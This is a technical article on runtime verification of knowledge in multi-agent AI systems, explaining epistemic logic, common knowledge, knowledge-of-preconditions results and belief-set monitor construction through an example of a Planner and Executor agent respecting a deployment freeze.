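# Runtime verification of knowledge in multi-agent AI systems

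## What it means to check knowledge while a system runs

Runtime verification of knowledge checks, while a group of software agents is running, whether the agents know what they need to know before they act. It combines epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, with runtime verification. Epistemic logic provides a precise language for requirements such as "the second agent knows that the first agent knows the rule". Runtime verification provides monitors, procedures that read a running system's events and return a verdict on a requirement.

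Two AI agents at a software company serve as the example throughout. The Planner decides what the company releases and when, and the Executor carries out the releases. The company sometimes declares a deployment freeze, a period when nobody may put new code into service. The letter p stands for the fact "a deployment freeze is in force". The Planner can read the release calendar, but the Executor has to wait for a message. Suppose the log shows that the Planner sent one. Whether the Executor knows p, and whether the Planner can rely on the Executor knowing it, still depends on what each agent can rule out.

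### Possible worlds

A possible-world model, also called a Kripke model, consists of a set of worlds, the facts true in each world, and a relation R_i for each agent i. The relation leads from world s to world t when agent i, being in s, cannot rule out that it is in t. The operator K_i means "agent i knows that", and van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, give its truth clause in one line:

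K_i φ is true at world s if and only if φ is true at every world t to which R_i leads from s.

The signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or") work as in ordinary logic.

The smallest useful model of the example has two worlds: w, where the freeze is in force and p is true, and v, where the freeze is not in force and p is false. The Planner can tell the two worlds apart, so its relation leads from each world only to itself. The Executor cannot tell them apart, so its relation leads from each world to both.

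If w is the actual world, K_P p ("the Planner knows p") is true, because w is the only world the Planner cannot rule out. K_E p is false, because the Executor cannot rule out v, where p is false. K_E ¬p is also false, because the Executor cannot rule out w, where p is true. So the Executor does not know whether there is a freeze.

The Executor does know that the Planner knows whether p. The formula K_P p ∨ K_P ¬p means "the Planner knows whether p". Its first half is true at w and its second half is true at v, so the whole formula holds in both worlds the Executor considers possible. This makes K_E (K_P p ∨ K_P ¬p) true, so the Executor knows it can ask the Planner about p. Moving K_E inside the disjunction gives K_E K_P p ∨ K_E K_P ¬p, which is false at w because the Executor does not know what the Planner's answer will be.

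Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give an example of the same pattern in a system that runs over time. A hidden bit is 0 or 1. At the third step, agent b receives a signal if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0, while agent a sees the same thing in either case. From then on, a knows that b knows the bit, but a does not know it. Agent b can learn from the absence of a signal only because Bollig's agents count steps. If b could not tell that the third step had passed, it could not rule out that the signal was still to come.

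A model also fixes what agents know about each other's knowledge. In the two-world model, the Planner knows that the Executor does not know p, since K_E p is false at w. A Planner that has sent a notice and is waiting to hear whether it arrived does not know this. To describe its situation, the model needs a third world, r, in which the freeze is in force and the Executor has read the notice. The Planner cannot tell w from r. In r, the Executor rules out every other world. Worlds w and r agree on p and differ only in what the Executor knows, which is one reason models of several agents can need many more worlds than there are combinations of facts.

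### Knowledge in a group

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes a hierarchy of ways a group can know something. Three of them recur in work on monitoring. Let G be the group made up of the Planner and the Executor.

E_G φ ("everyone in group G knows φ") is true when each member knows φ. D_G φ ("the group has distributed knowledge of φ") is true when someone who had all the members' information would know φ, which means that φ holds in every world that no member can rule out. C_G φ ("φ is common knowledge in the group") is true when everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on without end. This is the case when φ holds in every world reachable from the actual world by following the members' relations in any order for any finite number of steps.

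| Formula | Meaning | Two worlds, at w | Three worlds, at r |
|---|---|---|---|
| K_E p | the Executor knows p | false | true |
| K_P K_E p | the Planner knows that the Executor knows p | false | false |
| E_G p | both agents know p | false | true |
| D_G p | their pooled information settles p | true | true |
| C_G p | p is common knowledge | false | false |
| C_G (K_P p ∨ K_P ¬p) | it is common knowledge that the Planner knows whether p | true | true |

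The last column shows that both agents know p at r, but p is not common knowledge there. This is because the Planner's relation leads from r to w, the Executor's leads from w to v, and there is no freeze at v.

In the table, D_G p is true because the Planner knows p. A group can also have distributed knowledge of something that no single member knows. Suppose only the Planner knows that a freeze is in force, and only the Executor knows that a freeze would hold back tonight's patch. Neither knows that the patch must wait, but together they have distributed knowledge of it.

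These distinctions can change what an agent can do, as Halpern and Moses show with an old puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not her own. Both know that at least one child is muddy, but neither knows that the other knows it. Their father tells them together that at least one of them is muddy, then asks twice whether either can prove that she is. Both say no the first time. Each can then reason that the other would have said yes had she seen a clean face, so both say yes the second time. Both children already knew what their father announced, but if he had said nothing, or had told each of them privately, they would have kept saying no however often he asked.

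Private messages between agents have the same weakness. If the Executor's acknowledgement of the notice arrives, K_P K_E p becomes true, but the Executor does not know that the acknowledgement arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that when delivery is not guaranteed, no number of messages and acknowledgements produces common knowledge. If agents instead draw all their knowledge from one shared memory, the levels of the hierarchy coincide.

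### What the logic assumes about knowledge

Logicians usually assume that knowledge is true, so if K_i φ holds, φ holds too. They also assume that an agent that knows φ knows that it knows φ (positive introspection), and that an agent that does not know φ knows that it does not (negative introspection). These properties hold when the agent's relation divides the worlds into separate clusters whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The Planner's and the Executor's relations both do this. The resulting logic is called S5.

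Negative introspection is the most debatable of these principles, since people are often unaware that they don't know something. The truth clause is also an idealisation. If φ is true in all the worlds an agent considers possible, so is every logical consequence of φ, so the agent "knows" all of them. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, anyone who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would then know the weekday of July 26, 5018. Real agents cannot draw every such conclusion, which is why cryptography is useful.

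Halpern and Moses deal with this by attributing knowledge from outside. In their main definition, a processor knows whatever follows from the information available to it, even if it never works out the consequence. They accept that other definitions may suit some purposes, such as counting a fact as known only if it is explicitly in the processor's database. Under the main definition, a verdict that K_E p is true means that the Executor's information is enough to establish the freeze. The Executor may still fail to draw that conclusion or act on it. The difference is considerable for a language model, which can ignore a notice in its input.

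Unlike knowledge, belief need not be true, but it must be consistent. Suppose the company lifts the freeze at noon and the Executor still relies on the morning's notice. The actual world is now v, but the Executor's belief relation leads from v only to w, so it believes p even though p is false. No agent can know p in that situation. A verdict that an agent knows p therefore implies that the freeze is in force, and a monitor that cannot establish whether p is true cannot justify that verdict.

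### Checking in advance and checking one execution

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a given model. For a formula of knowledge and a finite model, a simple algorithm labels every world with the truth value of each part of the formula, starting with the smallest parts. For K_E (K_P p ∨ K_P ¬p), it first labels the worlds for p and ¬p, then for K_P p and K_P ¬p, then for the disjunction, and last for the whole formula. The running time is polynomial in the length of the formula and the size of the model, but n independent facts can give 2^n worlds, so twenty facts may mean about a million worlds.

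In engineering, model checking usually examines a system before anyone runs it. It uses a model of all the executions the system could have and checks whether every one meets the requirement. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) surveys methods for doing this when the requirements concern knowledge and time. The main obstacle is state explosion, which means that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description.

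*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) describes runtime verification as covering techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Checking a single run is computationally easier than checking all possible runs. Deciding whether a nondeterministic automaton accepts one given sequence takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas deciding whether one automaton accepts everything another accepts is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory. Runtime verification also checks the real system, whose behaviour may differ from the model. However, it covers only the runs observed, and a run without violations does not establish that the next one will be free of them. Detecting a violation also does not repair it, so someone has to decide separately how to respond.

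Leucker and Schallhart consider it an advantage that a monitor can work on a black box, a system for which no model exists. This advantage is mostly lost when a requirement is about knowledge, because whether the Executor knows p depends on executions that did not take place but would have looked the same to the Executor. Bollig notes that classical monitoring corresponds to a model in which any event can happen at any step. Under that model, an Executor that cannot see the calendar may receive a notice whether or not there is a freeze. Receiving one therefore doesn't let it rule out either case, and it never comes to know p. To get useful verdicts, the designer has to supply a model that specifies when notices go out and who can see them. If the model is wrong about this, the verdicts can be wrong too.

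A knowledge monitor follows one execution and compares it with all the others that some agent cannot distinguish from it. It has to update this set of alternatives as events come in. One way to do this is product update, which combines the current model with a description of the latest event.

### Why a monitor may return "undecided"

For example, the Executor may be required to deploy nothing until it knows whether a freeze is in force. At the start of the day, it has not deployed anything or learned whether there is a freeze. It has not violated the requirement but could do so at the next event, so a verdict of "true" or "false" would be premature. If the Executor learns the answer before deploying anything, the requirement is met regardless of what follows, but deploying first violates it permanently.

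In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define this for properties of event sequences. The verdict is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. They consider a scheme with only two verdicts misleading. The example supports this, because a monitor using such a scheme would have to report success or failure in the morning, before anything relevant had happened.

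Limited observation is a second reason the monitor may be unable to decide. It may see the Planner send a notice but not see the Executor's inbox. If the Executor then deploys, the monitor cannot tell whether the Executor knew what the notice said. Bollig covers both cases by defining the verdicts in terms of what the monitor knows. The verdict is "true" if the monitor knows that the property holds of the execution, "false" if it knows that the property fails, and undecided otherwise. When the property is itself about knowledge, such as "the Executor knows p", the monitor can report "true" only if it knows that the Executor knows p.

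Bollig also proves that a definite verdict on a whole execution is permanent. An "undecided" verdict can be permanent too. Suppose the Executor must eventually learn of every freeze the company declares. If notices can always be late and new freezes can always follow, no finite sequence of events can show whether this requirement is met, so the monitor returns "undecided" for ever. Adding a deadline lets the monitor report a violation when the deadline is missed, provided it observes enough to detect this.

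### Where the parts came from

Modern epistemic logic is usually dated to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Saul Kripke's work on models for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, matured at about the same time. The philosopher David Lewis and the sociologist Morris Friedell independently described common knowledge in 1969. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) credits John McCarthy with showing in 1978 that common knowledge matters for artificial intelligence, and Halpern and Moses with showing the same for distributed computing.

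Computer scientists then redefined a world as a snapshot of the whole system. In this model, called an interpreted system, each agent has a local state in every snapshot and cannot tell two snapshots apart if its local state is the same in both. The relations between worlds now come from the system's design instead of being drawn by hand. Several groups arrived at this idea separately, and Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi made it standard with their textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995). Halpern and Vardi had also proposed checking knowledge by model checking instead of logical proof. Lomuscio and Penczek date the first such result for multi-agent systems to 1999.

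Jan Plaza, Johan van Benthem and the trio of Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki developed dynamic epistemic logic, which added events to the logic of knowledge, from public announcements to private messages. Runtime verification grew out of model checking, with early work on temporal logic by Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu around 2001, although the chapter *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that other communities had studied monitoring under other names for much longer. Bollig's 2026 notes connect the two fields by treating monitoring, the diagnosis of hidden faults and the protection of secrets as questions about what an observer can know from the events it has seen.

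## Turning a shared constraint into a formula

The sentence "nobody deploys during a freeze" can be made precise in several ways, and a monitor needs one specific version to test. The company may want to restrict what the agents do, what the deploying agent knows when it acts, or what the agents know about the rule itself. The formulas for these versions use a few more symbols. The arrow → means "if … then", □ means "at every moment of the run", d_E stands for "the Executor is deploying", and q stands for "the company has a rule against deploying during a freeze".

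### Four versions of the rule

| Requirement | Formula | What it rules out | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment happens during a freeze | □(d_E → ¬p) | deployments while p is true | the deployments and the true state of the freeze |
| The Executor knows there is no freeze when it deploys | □(d_E → K_E ¬p) | also deployments that avoid a freeze by luck | also everything the Executor has observed, and a model of the alternatives |
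| Every agent knows the rule | E_G q | an agent that has not learned the rule | what has reached each agent, and a model of the alternatives |
| The rule is common knowledge | C_G q | also doubt, at any depth, about whether others know it | evidence of a public event or a shared set-up |

The first version needs no epistemic logic. The monitor compares each deployment with the release calendar and reports "false" at the first one that falls in a freeze. Until then, its verdict stays undecided as long as further deployments are possible. An Executor that deploys without checking satisfies this version on any day without a freeze. That deployment violates the second version because the Executor could not rule out a freeze when it acted.

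The second version implies the first, since an agent can know only what is true, and the fourth implies the third. But knowing the rule does not imply obeying it. The second version also does not imply the third, because an Executor may check the calendar before every deployment without having heard of the rule.

Either version about q can come out true merely because of how the model was built. Halpern and Moses point out that any fact true at every point of a system is common knowledge in it, even among processors that observe nothing. If every world in the model has the rule, the monitor will report that the rule is common knowledge whatever messages the agents receive. The model therefore needs worlds in which the company doesn't have the rule, and also runs in which the rule exists and an agent breaks it.

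The designer also has to say who belongs to G. A company that starts new agents during the day cannot list every member in advance. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (Humml and Schröder, 2022) gives a logic that defines a group by a property, so a requirement can cover "all agents with permission to deploy". The logic assumes that nobody is uncertain about who has the property, so it cannot represent a Planner that is unsure whether a new agent has permission to deploy.

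Halpern and Moses take from earlier work on conversation two ways that q can become common knowledge. Everyone can witness an event together, or everyone can belong to the same community, which is how licensed drivers share the meaning of a red light. For software agents, membership corresponds to information that every agent receives before it joins the system. A monitor can therefore test C_G q by checking that the start-up procedure installs the rule in every agent, provided the procedure is itself common knowledge in the model.

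### Why obeying the rule requires knowledge

The second version is necessary even though the company's policy does not mention knowledge. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows this with the knowledge of preconditions principle, which states that if φ must be true whenever agent i performs an action, then K_i φ must also be true whenever i performs it. In one of the paper's examples, a cash machine may pay only customers with enough credit. When the machine cannot reach the bank, it has to turn away a customer whose credit is good, because it cannot tell her from one whose credit is bad.

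If the Executor obeys the rule in every possible run, and its local state alone determines whether it deploys, then it deploys only when it knows that there is no freeze. Suppose it deployed at some moment without knowing this. By the truth clause for K_E, there is another possible moment that the Executor cannot tell from this one and at which a freeze is in force. Its local state is the same at both moments, so it would also deploy during the freeze and break the rule.

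The first two versions therefore hold or fail together across all the runs of such a system. In a single run they can differ, which makes the second one useful to a monitor. A lucky deployment does no harm in its own run, but it shows that the same system has another possible run in which the Executor deploys during a freeze. *Fire!* (2021), an analysis of coordination among agents that may be faulty, more generally recommends showing that agents act without the necessary knowledge as an effective way to prove a protocol incorrect.

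The principle assumes that the action is what Moses calls conscious, meaning that the agent's local state completely determines whether it acts. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) meets this condition by assuming deterministic protocols, but a language model that samples its output at random may not meet it. The principle also assumes that the precondition holds without exception, which a company gives up if it tolerates a small rate of mistakes. The theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems, though Moses notes that variants of it do.

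*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to random choices and probabilistic requirements. In its example, Alice and Bob should fire together, and each message between them has a 10 percent chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages and later fires whatever happens. Bob fires if at least one message arrives, and he replies "yes" or "no" to tell Alice whether he will fire. When Alice fires, Bob fires too with probability 0.99, which meets the requirement of 0.95. But in 0.9 percent of runs, both her messages get lost and Bob's "no" arrives, so Alice fires while certain that Bob will not.

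Their main theorem is that if φ is suitably independent of the action, the agent's expected degree of belief in φ when it acts equals the probability that φ is true when it acts. It follows that if this probability is 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent's degree of belief when it acts is at least 1 − ε. For example, if there is no freeze in 99 percent of the Executor's deployments, then ε is 0.1, and in at least 90 percent of those deployments the Executor's information must make it at least 90 percent likely that there is no freeze. A monitor for such a requirement has to check many runs, because a single deployment on weak evidence does not show that the system misses its target.

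### When agents have to act together

One agent can obey the freeze rule alone, so the rule requires only that the deploying agent know ¬p. Suppose instead that the Planner must switch customers to a new version at the same moment the Executor starts it, and that neither may act without the other. Halpern and Moses prove that such actions require common knowledge. Their example is two generals who must attack together or not at all.

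Let ψ be "both agents are acting now", and suppose ψ is true. The Planner follows a deterministic protocol, so it also acts at every moment it cannot tell from this one. Because the protocol is correct, the Executor acts at all those moments as well. So ψ is true at every moment the Planner considers possible, which means the Planner knows ψ. The same argument applies to the Executor, so whenever ψ is true, both agents know it. Since ψ is true at every moment either agent considers possible, both also know that both know it, and repeating the step gives every further level of knowledge.

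Moses extends this result to preconditions. If the Executor may start the new version only when there is no freeze, then the absence of a freeze must be common knowledge when the two agents act, even if the policy does not restrict the Planner.

New common knowledge has to reach all members at the same instant, which is often impossible. Halpern and Moses prove that it cannot arise if there is even slight uncertainty about when agents start and how long messages take. They therefore define weaker states for looser kinds of coordination. If the agents may act within ε seconds of each other, they need only ε-common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know the fact, and to know that this state holds, within an interval of ε seconds. Eventual common knowledge drops the time limit. In timestamped common knowledge, each agent knows these things when its own clock shows a given time. If the clocks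 differ by at most δ and messages take at most ε, the Planner can stamp its message with the sending time plus ε + δ. When each clock shows that time, the two agents have timestamped common knowledge that the Planner sent the message. If messages can get lost, no protocol can guarantee even that one agent's action will eventually follow the other's, though a protocol can make this very likely.

*Common Knowledge, Regained* instead changes the definition of common knowledge by tying each agent's knowledge to a local event. When the Planner sends a notice, it knows that the Executor, on receiving it, will know that the Planner knew the content when sending it, and so on. The content of a note that a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver can be common knowledge in this sense, as long as pigeons always arrive. The definition depends on the two events co-occurring, which means that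 in every possible history, either both happen, perhaps at different times, or neither does.

Actions that must follow one another require only nested knowledge. Suppose the Executor may deploy only after the Planner has approved the build, and the Planner may approve only a build that has passed its tests. Let b be "the build has passed its tests". Moses proves that K_E K_P b must be true when the Executor deploys, and that each further agent in the chain adds one knowledge operator. The theorem assumes that agents remember having acted and that the condition, once true, stays true. This holds for b but not for the absence of a freeze, because the company can declare one between the approval and the deployment, so the Executor has to establish ¬p again when it deploys.

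### Requirements of ignorance

Some requirements forbid knowledge. The company may have declared the freeze because of a security flaw that it has not disclosed. If s stands for "there is an undisclosed flaw", the Executor should know p but never know s, and the designer can write the second requirement as □¬K_E s. Bollig uses the same pattern for opacity, the property that an observer never learns that a secret event has occurred, and notes that the observer may still learn that the event has not occurred. To also keep the Executor from learning that there is no flaw, the designer has to add □¬K_E ¬s. The first formula already limits what the Executor may learn on days without a flaw. If the Executor could rule out a flaw on every such day, it would know there was a flaw whenever it could not rule one out.

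A single specification can demand both knowledge and ignorance. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, use the puzzle of the dining cryptographers. Either one of three cryptographers or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner, and they want to find out which without exposing a colleague. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins in view match, except that a cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three has paid. In that case, each cryptographer i who has not paid should satisfy the following formula, where j and k are the other two:

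K_i (paid_j ∨ paid_k) ∧ ¬K_i paid_j ∧ ¬K_i paid_k

An incomplete model affects the two kinds of requirement differently. If the Executor can read a shared ticket system that the monitor's model leaves out, the monitor may underestimate what the Executor knows. This produces false alarms for □(d_E → K_E ¬p), but for □¬K_E s it means that the monitor can miss a leak.

### Knowledge or belief

Knowledge may be too strong a requirement if agents can send false messages. Kuznets (2024), in *Communication Modalities*, considers systems in which a faulty agent can send any message at any time and may have false records of its own past. No agent in such a system can know that a particular event took place, because its records could look the same if they were all fake. A monitor that required knowledge would reject every deployment that relied on the company having lifted a freeze.

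Kuznets therefore replaces K_i φ with a form of belief that Moses had proposed earlier:

B_i φ = K_i (correct_i → φ)

Here correct_i means that agent i is free of faults. The Executor believes ¬p in this sense if there is no freeze in any world that it cannot rule out and in which it is correct. If the Executor is correct, its belief is true, so □(d_E → B_E ¬p) gives the same protection as the version with knowledge. The formula gives no protection if the Executor is faulty, so the monitor also has to test □(d_E → ¬p).

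The Executor cannot rule out worlds in which the Planner is lying, so one message from the Planner may not be enough for belief. According to Kuznets, a message φ from agent j conveys only that if j is correct, then j believes φ. If at most f agents can be faulty and f + 1 different agents send the same message φ, at least one of them must be correct, so φ is true. With one possibly faulty agent, the Executor needs matching messages from two different agents. This works only if correct agents never pass on what they have not established themselves, because otherwise two agents could both be repeating the same forged notice.

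### Mistakes in writing the formula

Whether a message produces knowledge depends on what else could have happened, so a log entry showing that the Planner sent a notice does not by itself establish K_E p, though it is much easier to test. In an example from Moses, Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and he receives it at time 2. If every message takes exactly one step, Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has it. If messages can be late or get lost, she does not know this, even though the same events took place. A notice that arrives may also be out of date by the time the Executor acts.

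Another mistake is to read D_G φ as "some agent knows φ", for which Halpern and Moses have a separate operator, S_G φ. With tonight's patch, the two agents have distributed knowledge that it must wait, but neither can act on this until they share what they know. Distributed knowledge is therefore a poor condition for action, but it is the right notion for secrecy among agents that may pool what they know, where the requirement is □¬D_G s. The clause that Lomuscio and Penczek print for distributed knowledge is mistaken, because it requires φ to hold in every world that at least one member cannot rule out, which is the definition of E_G φ.

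Knowledge also does not guarantee compliance. The knowledge of preconditions principle implies that an Executor that reliably obeys the rule knows ¬p when it deploys, but not that an Executor that knows p will hold back. Language models sometimes break rules that they can state correctly. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) sets separate requirements for knowledge and action. After a disturbance, the agents must regain accurate beliefs within one time limit and keep them for a minimum period. They must then return to optimal actions within a second limit and sustain those too. The article uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, so a designer who adopts the scheme for agents exposed to false messages still has to choose between them. Inferring knowledge from compliance can also fail, because an Executor that never deploys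 satisfies □(d_E → K_E ¬p) without knowing anything about the freeze.

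## Building a monitor from a model of the system

A monitor for "the Executor knows p" must track every execution that would have looked the same to the Executor so far. Bollig shows how to construct such a monitor automatically from a model of the system and a formula. The monitor is a finite automaton that reads one agent's observations. After each observation, it accepts if the agent knows that the formula is true and rejects otherwise.

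### The system and what an agent sees

The designer describes the system as a Büchi automaton, which has finitely many states, some of them marked as accepting. Each transition carries the set of propositions that are true at that step. The possible executions are the infinite paths that visit accepting states infinitely often. This condition lets the designer exclude, for example, paths on which a delayed message never arrives.

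Each agent i sees only some of the propositions. If the Executor can see r but not e, it cannot tell a step where both are true from a step where only r is true. Agent i cannot distinguish two executions at step k if its observations were the same at every step up to k. This definition gives agents perfect recall, since a difference at any earlier step is enough to tell two executions apart. It also lets them count steps, because a step where an agent sees nothing still counts as an empty observation.

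Requirements are formulas of epistemic linear temporal logic, which adds K_i to a logic of time. Besides □, this section uses ◇φ for "φ is true now or at some later step" and ◇⁻φ for "φ is true now or was true at some earlier step". The truth clause for knowledge has the same form as before, with pairs of an execution and a step as the worlds:

K_i φ is true at step k of an execution if and only if φ is true at step k of every execution that i cannot distinguish from it at step k.

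An agent that knows φ at one step will therefore always know that φ was once true. This is of limited help with the freeze rule, because the company may have declared a freeze since then.

### Recording where the formula is true

To test K_i φ, the monitor must determine whether φ is true in each situation the agent considers possible. The state of the system may not be enough to determine this. Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, give an example that fits the deployment freeze. In one execution, a freeze is in force at the first step only, and in another there is never a freeze. Both reach the same state q at the second step and stay there, and the agent observes nothing in either. The formula ◇⁻p is true in the first execution and false in the other, so a monitor that stored only "the system is in q" could not evaluate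 it. The monitor has to store two possibilities, q after a freeze and q without one.

Bollig's construction adds information to the system automaton, working from the innermost part of the formula outwards. For a single proposition, it adds a bit that records whether the proposition was true at the latest step. Negation swaps the two values of the bit, and a conjunction runs the automata for its two halves side by side. The operator ◇⁻ needs another bit, which changes to 1 when the formula it applies to first becomes true and stays at 1.

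Operators about the future take more work, because their truth depends on steps that have not happened yet. For ◇φ, the automaton splits into one branch for the case that φ will come true and another for the case that it won't. If φ comes true, the second branch ends. The acceptance condition rules out any path that stays on the first branch forever without φ coming true.

The finished automaton, A_φ, has the same executions as the system, and each of its states is labeled 1 if φ is true there and 0 if it is false. The designer then deletes every state from which no accepting path continues. If these states remained, the monitor would include beginnings that no complete execution has, and could miss knowledge that the agent has.

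### The belief-set automaton

The monitor for K_i φ is a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of states of A_φ. Bollig calls them belief sets.

- The monitor starts with the set that contains only the initial state of A_φ.
- When agent i observes o, the monitor replaces its current set B by δ(B, o) = {q′ : A_φ has a transition from some q in B to q′ that looks like o to agent i}.
- The monitor accepts if every state in the current set has the label 1.

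The construction is correct because, after any sequence of observations, the belief set contains exactly the states that A_φ can reach on a path that produces those observations. This invariant holds at the start. If it holds after a sequence u, it also holds after one more observation o, because every path that produces u followed by o consists of a path that produces u and one more transition that produces o. The transition rule collects the endpoints of all such transitions.

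Since A_φ has no dead ends, each state in the belief set lies on at least one complete execution compatible with the observations. The labels of these states are therefore all 1 exactly when φ is true in every compatible execution, which is the condition for K_i φ to be true. The belief set holds everything about the observations that can affect later verdicts on the formula, so the monitor does not store the observations themselves.

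### A hidden error, step by step

The following system is one of Bollig's examples with the names changed. A notice service passes the company's freeze notices on to the Executor and shows a green signal (g) or a red one (r) at each step. Let e mean "the service has just lost a notice", which the Executor cannot see. The signal stays green forever unless the service loses a notice. If it does, the signal is green at that step and the next, then red forever.

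Three states are enough to model this. In N, the service has not lost a notice. In L, it has just lost one. In R, the loss is at least one step old, and from then on the signal can only be red. The formula to monitor is K_E ◇⁻e, "the Executor knows that the service has lost a notice". N has the label 0, and L and R have the label 1. The table shows an execution in which the service loses a notice at step 2.

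| Step | True at this step | The Executor sees | Belief set | K_E ◇⁻e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | nothing yet | {N} | false |
| 1 | g | green | {N, L} | false |
| 2 | g and e | green | {N, L, R} | false |
| 3 | g | green | {N, L, R} | false |
| 4 | r | red | {R} | true |

After the first green signal, the Executor cannot rule out that the service has just lost a notice, so L joins N in the belief set. After the second, the loss could also have happened one step earlier. Only R has a transition with a red signal, so the red signal at step 4 removes every other possibility. Given the model, the Executor could also work out that the loss happened at step 2, but the belief set does not contain this because the formula does not require it.

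A red signal at step 2 would have emptied the belief set, because neither N nor L allows one. An empty set contains no state with the label 0, so the monitor would have accepted, whatever the formula. Bollig's proof covers only observations that the model can produce. An implementation should therefore check for the empty set and report that the model is wrong.

### From belief sets to three verdicts

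The verdict in the table concerns the present step and can change in either direction. For example, the Executor may know ¬p at one step and no longer know it at the next. A requirement such as □¬e ("the service never loses a notice") concerns the whole execution. Bollig produces the three verdicts for such a requirement by running two belief-set automata in parallel on the same observations. One accepts when the observer knows that the execution satisfies the requirement, and the other accepts when the observer knows that it does not. If neither accepts, the verdict is undecided. They cannot both accept as long as at least one execution is compatible with the observations.

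In the execution above, the verdict on □¬e is undecided until step 3 and becomes "false" at step 4.

### Testing beforehand whether the monitor can answer

Before installing a monitor, a designer can find out whether the observations will ever be informative enough. A system is diagnosable for an error e if the observer eventually learns of every error:

□(e → ◇K_i ◇⁻e)

Usually the observer should also learn that e has occurred within some fixed number of steps D. If e is a secret, the designer instead wants opacity, □¬K_i ◇⁻e, which means that observer i never knows e has occurred. A system can lack both properties, for instance if some losses turn the signal red and others leave no trace.

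Bollig compares four systems. In the notice service example, each can show green forever without an error, but they differ in what happens when the service loses a notice. The last column shows whether a definite verdict on □¬e always remains possible.

| System | Signals from the loss onwards | When the Executor learns of the loss | Opaque for e | Verdict on □¬e always possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
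| S₁ | green twice, then red for ever | two steps later | no | yes |
| S₂ | green for ever | never | yes | no |
| S₃ | no signal at that step, then green for ever | immediately | no | yes |
| S₄ | green for any finite number of steps, then red for ever | eventually, with no fixed limit | no | yes |

In S₃, the Executor learns of the loss from a missing signal and has to remember it, since everything afterwards looks normal. In S₄, the signal always turns red eventually, but no fixed waiting time is long enough for a green signal to prove that an earlier notice got through. Requiring detection "eventually" differs from requiring it "within D steps" here only because the model excludes paths on which the signal stays green forever after a loss. Bollig notes that the two requirements coincide for finite automata in which every state is accepting.

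The test for a fixed delay D looks for two executions with the same observations up to step k + D, where one has an error at step k and the other has no error up to step k + D. The observer always knows of an error within D steps if and only if no such pair exists. An algorithm can search for a pair by running two copies of the system side by side, which takes polynomial time if D is written in unary, where a delay of 100 has length 100. In S₂, the error-free execution and any execution with a loss form such a pair for every D.

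For a single observer, Bollig also proves that detecting errors within D steps is equivalent to confirming their absence with the same delay. In S₁, if the Executor sees a green signal at step 10, it knows that the service had lost nothing up to step 8. It can then treat the lack of a notice as evidence about the freeze up to step 8, but not about steps 9 and 10.

Opacity is harder to test because no pair of executions can refute it. A leak requires a sequence of observations for which *every* compatible execution contains the secret, so the algorithm must search through belief sets. Bollig shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The hardness proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether an automaton M accepts every string. It constructs a system that either performs a secret action and then outputs any string,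 or performs no secret action and outputs only strings that M accepts. A string that M rejects would reveal the secret, so the system is opaque exactly if M accepts every string.

The property in the last column is called monitorability. A requirement is monitorable if every possible sequence of observations has some continuation that leads to "true" or "false". To test this, an algorithm builds the two belief-set automata and checks whether a definite verdict is reachable from every combination of states that can occur. A monitorable requirement may still never receive a verdict. In S₁, for example, □¬e is monitorable, but the monitor never reaches a verdict on it as long as the service works properly.

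### What nested knowledge costs

If A_φ has n states, there are 2^n possible belief sets. The formula K_E ◇⁻s means "the Executor knows that the secret event s has happened". Recording whether s has happened doubles a system's m states to 2m, so there are up to 2^(2m) belief sets. The construction then combines each belief set with a system state so that the result can be used in building larger formulas. With m = 10, this gives up to 10 × 2^20 states, or about ten million.

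To monitor K_P K_E ◇⁻s, "the Planner knows that the Executor knows that s has happened", the procedure forms sets of these ten million states. The number of such sets has more than three million digits. Each further knowledge operator adds another exponential. The complexity is therefore non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it for all formulas. Bollig credits van der Meyden and Shilov (1999) with identifying this blow-up. For formulas with at most k nested knowledge operators, *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (2018) proves that k-fold exponential time is enough, even if what agents can observe changes during the execution.

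These figures are worst cases, and many belief sets never occur. The model of S₁ has three states, which form eight subsets, but only the four in the table above can arise from observations the model allows.

Nesting knowledge operators makes model checking harder mainly when the nesting switches between agents. Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2019) measured complexity by alternation depth, which increases with each switch. The formula K_E ◇K_E p has alternation depth one because both knowledge operators belong to the Executor, while K_P K_E p has depth two. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for formulas that have depth one and refer only to the present and future, which is no harder than for formulas without knowledge operators. The formulas for diagnosability and opacity also have depth one, but they refer to the past, so this result does not cover them.

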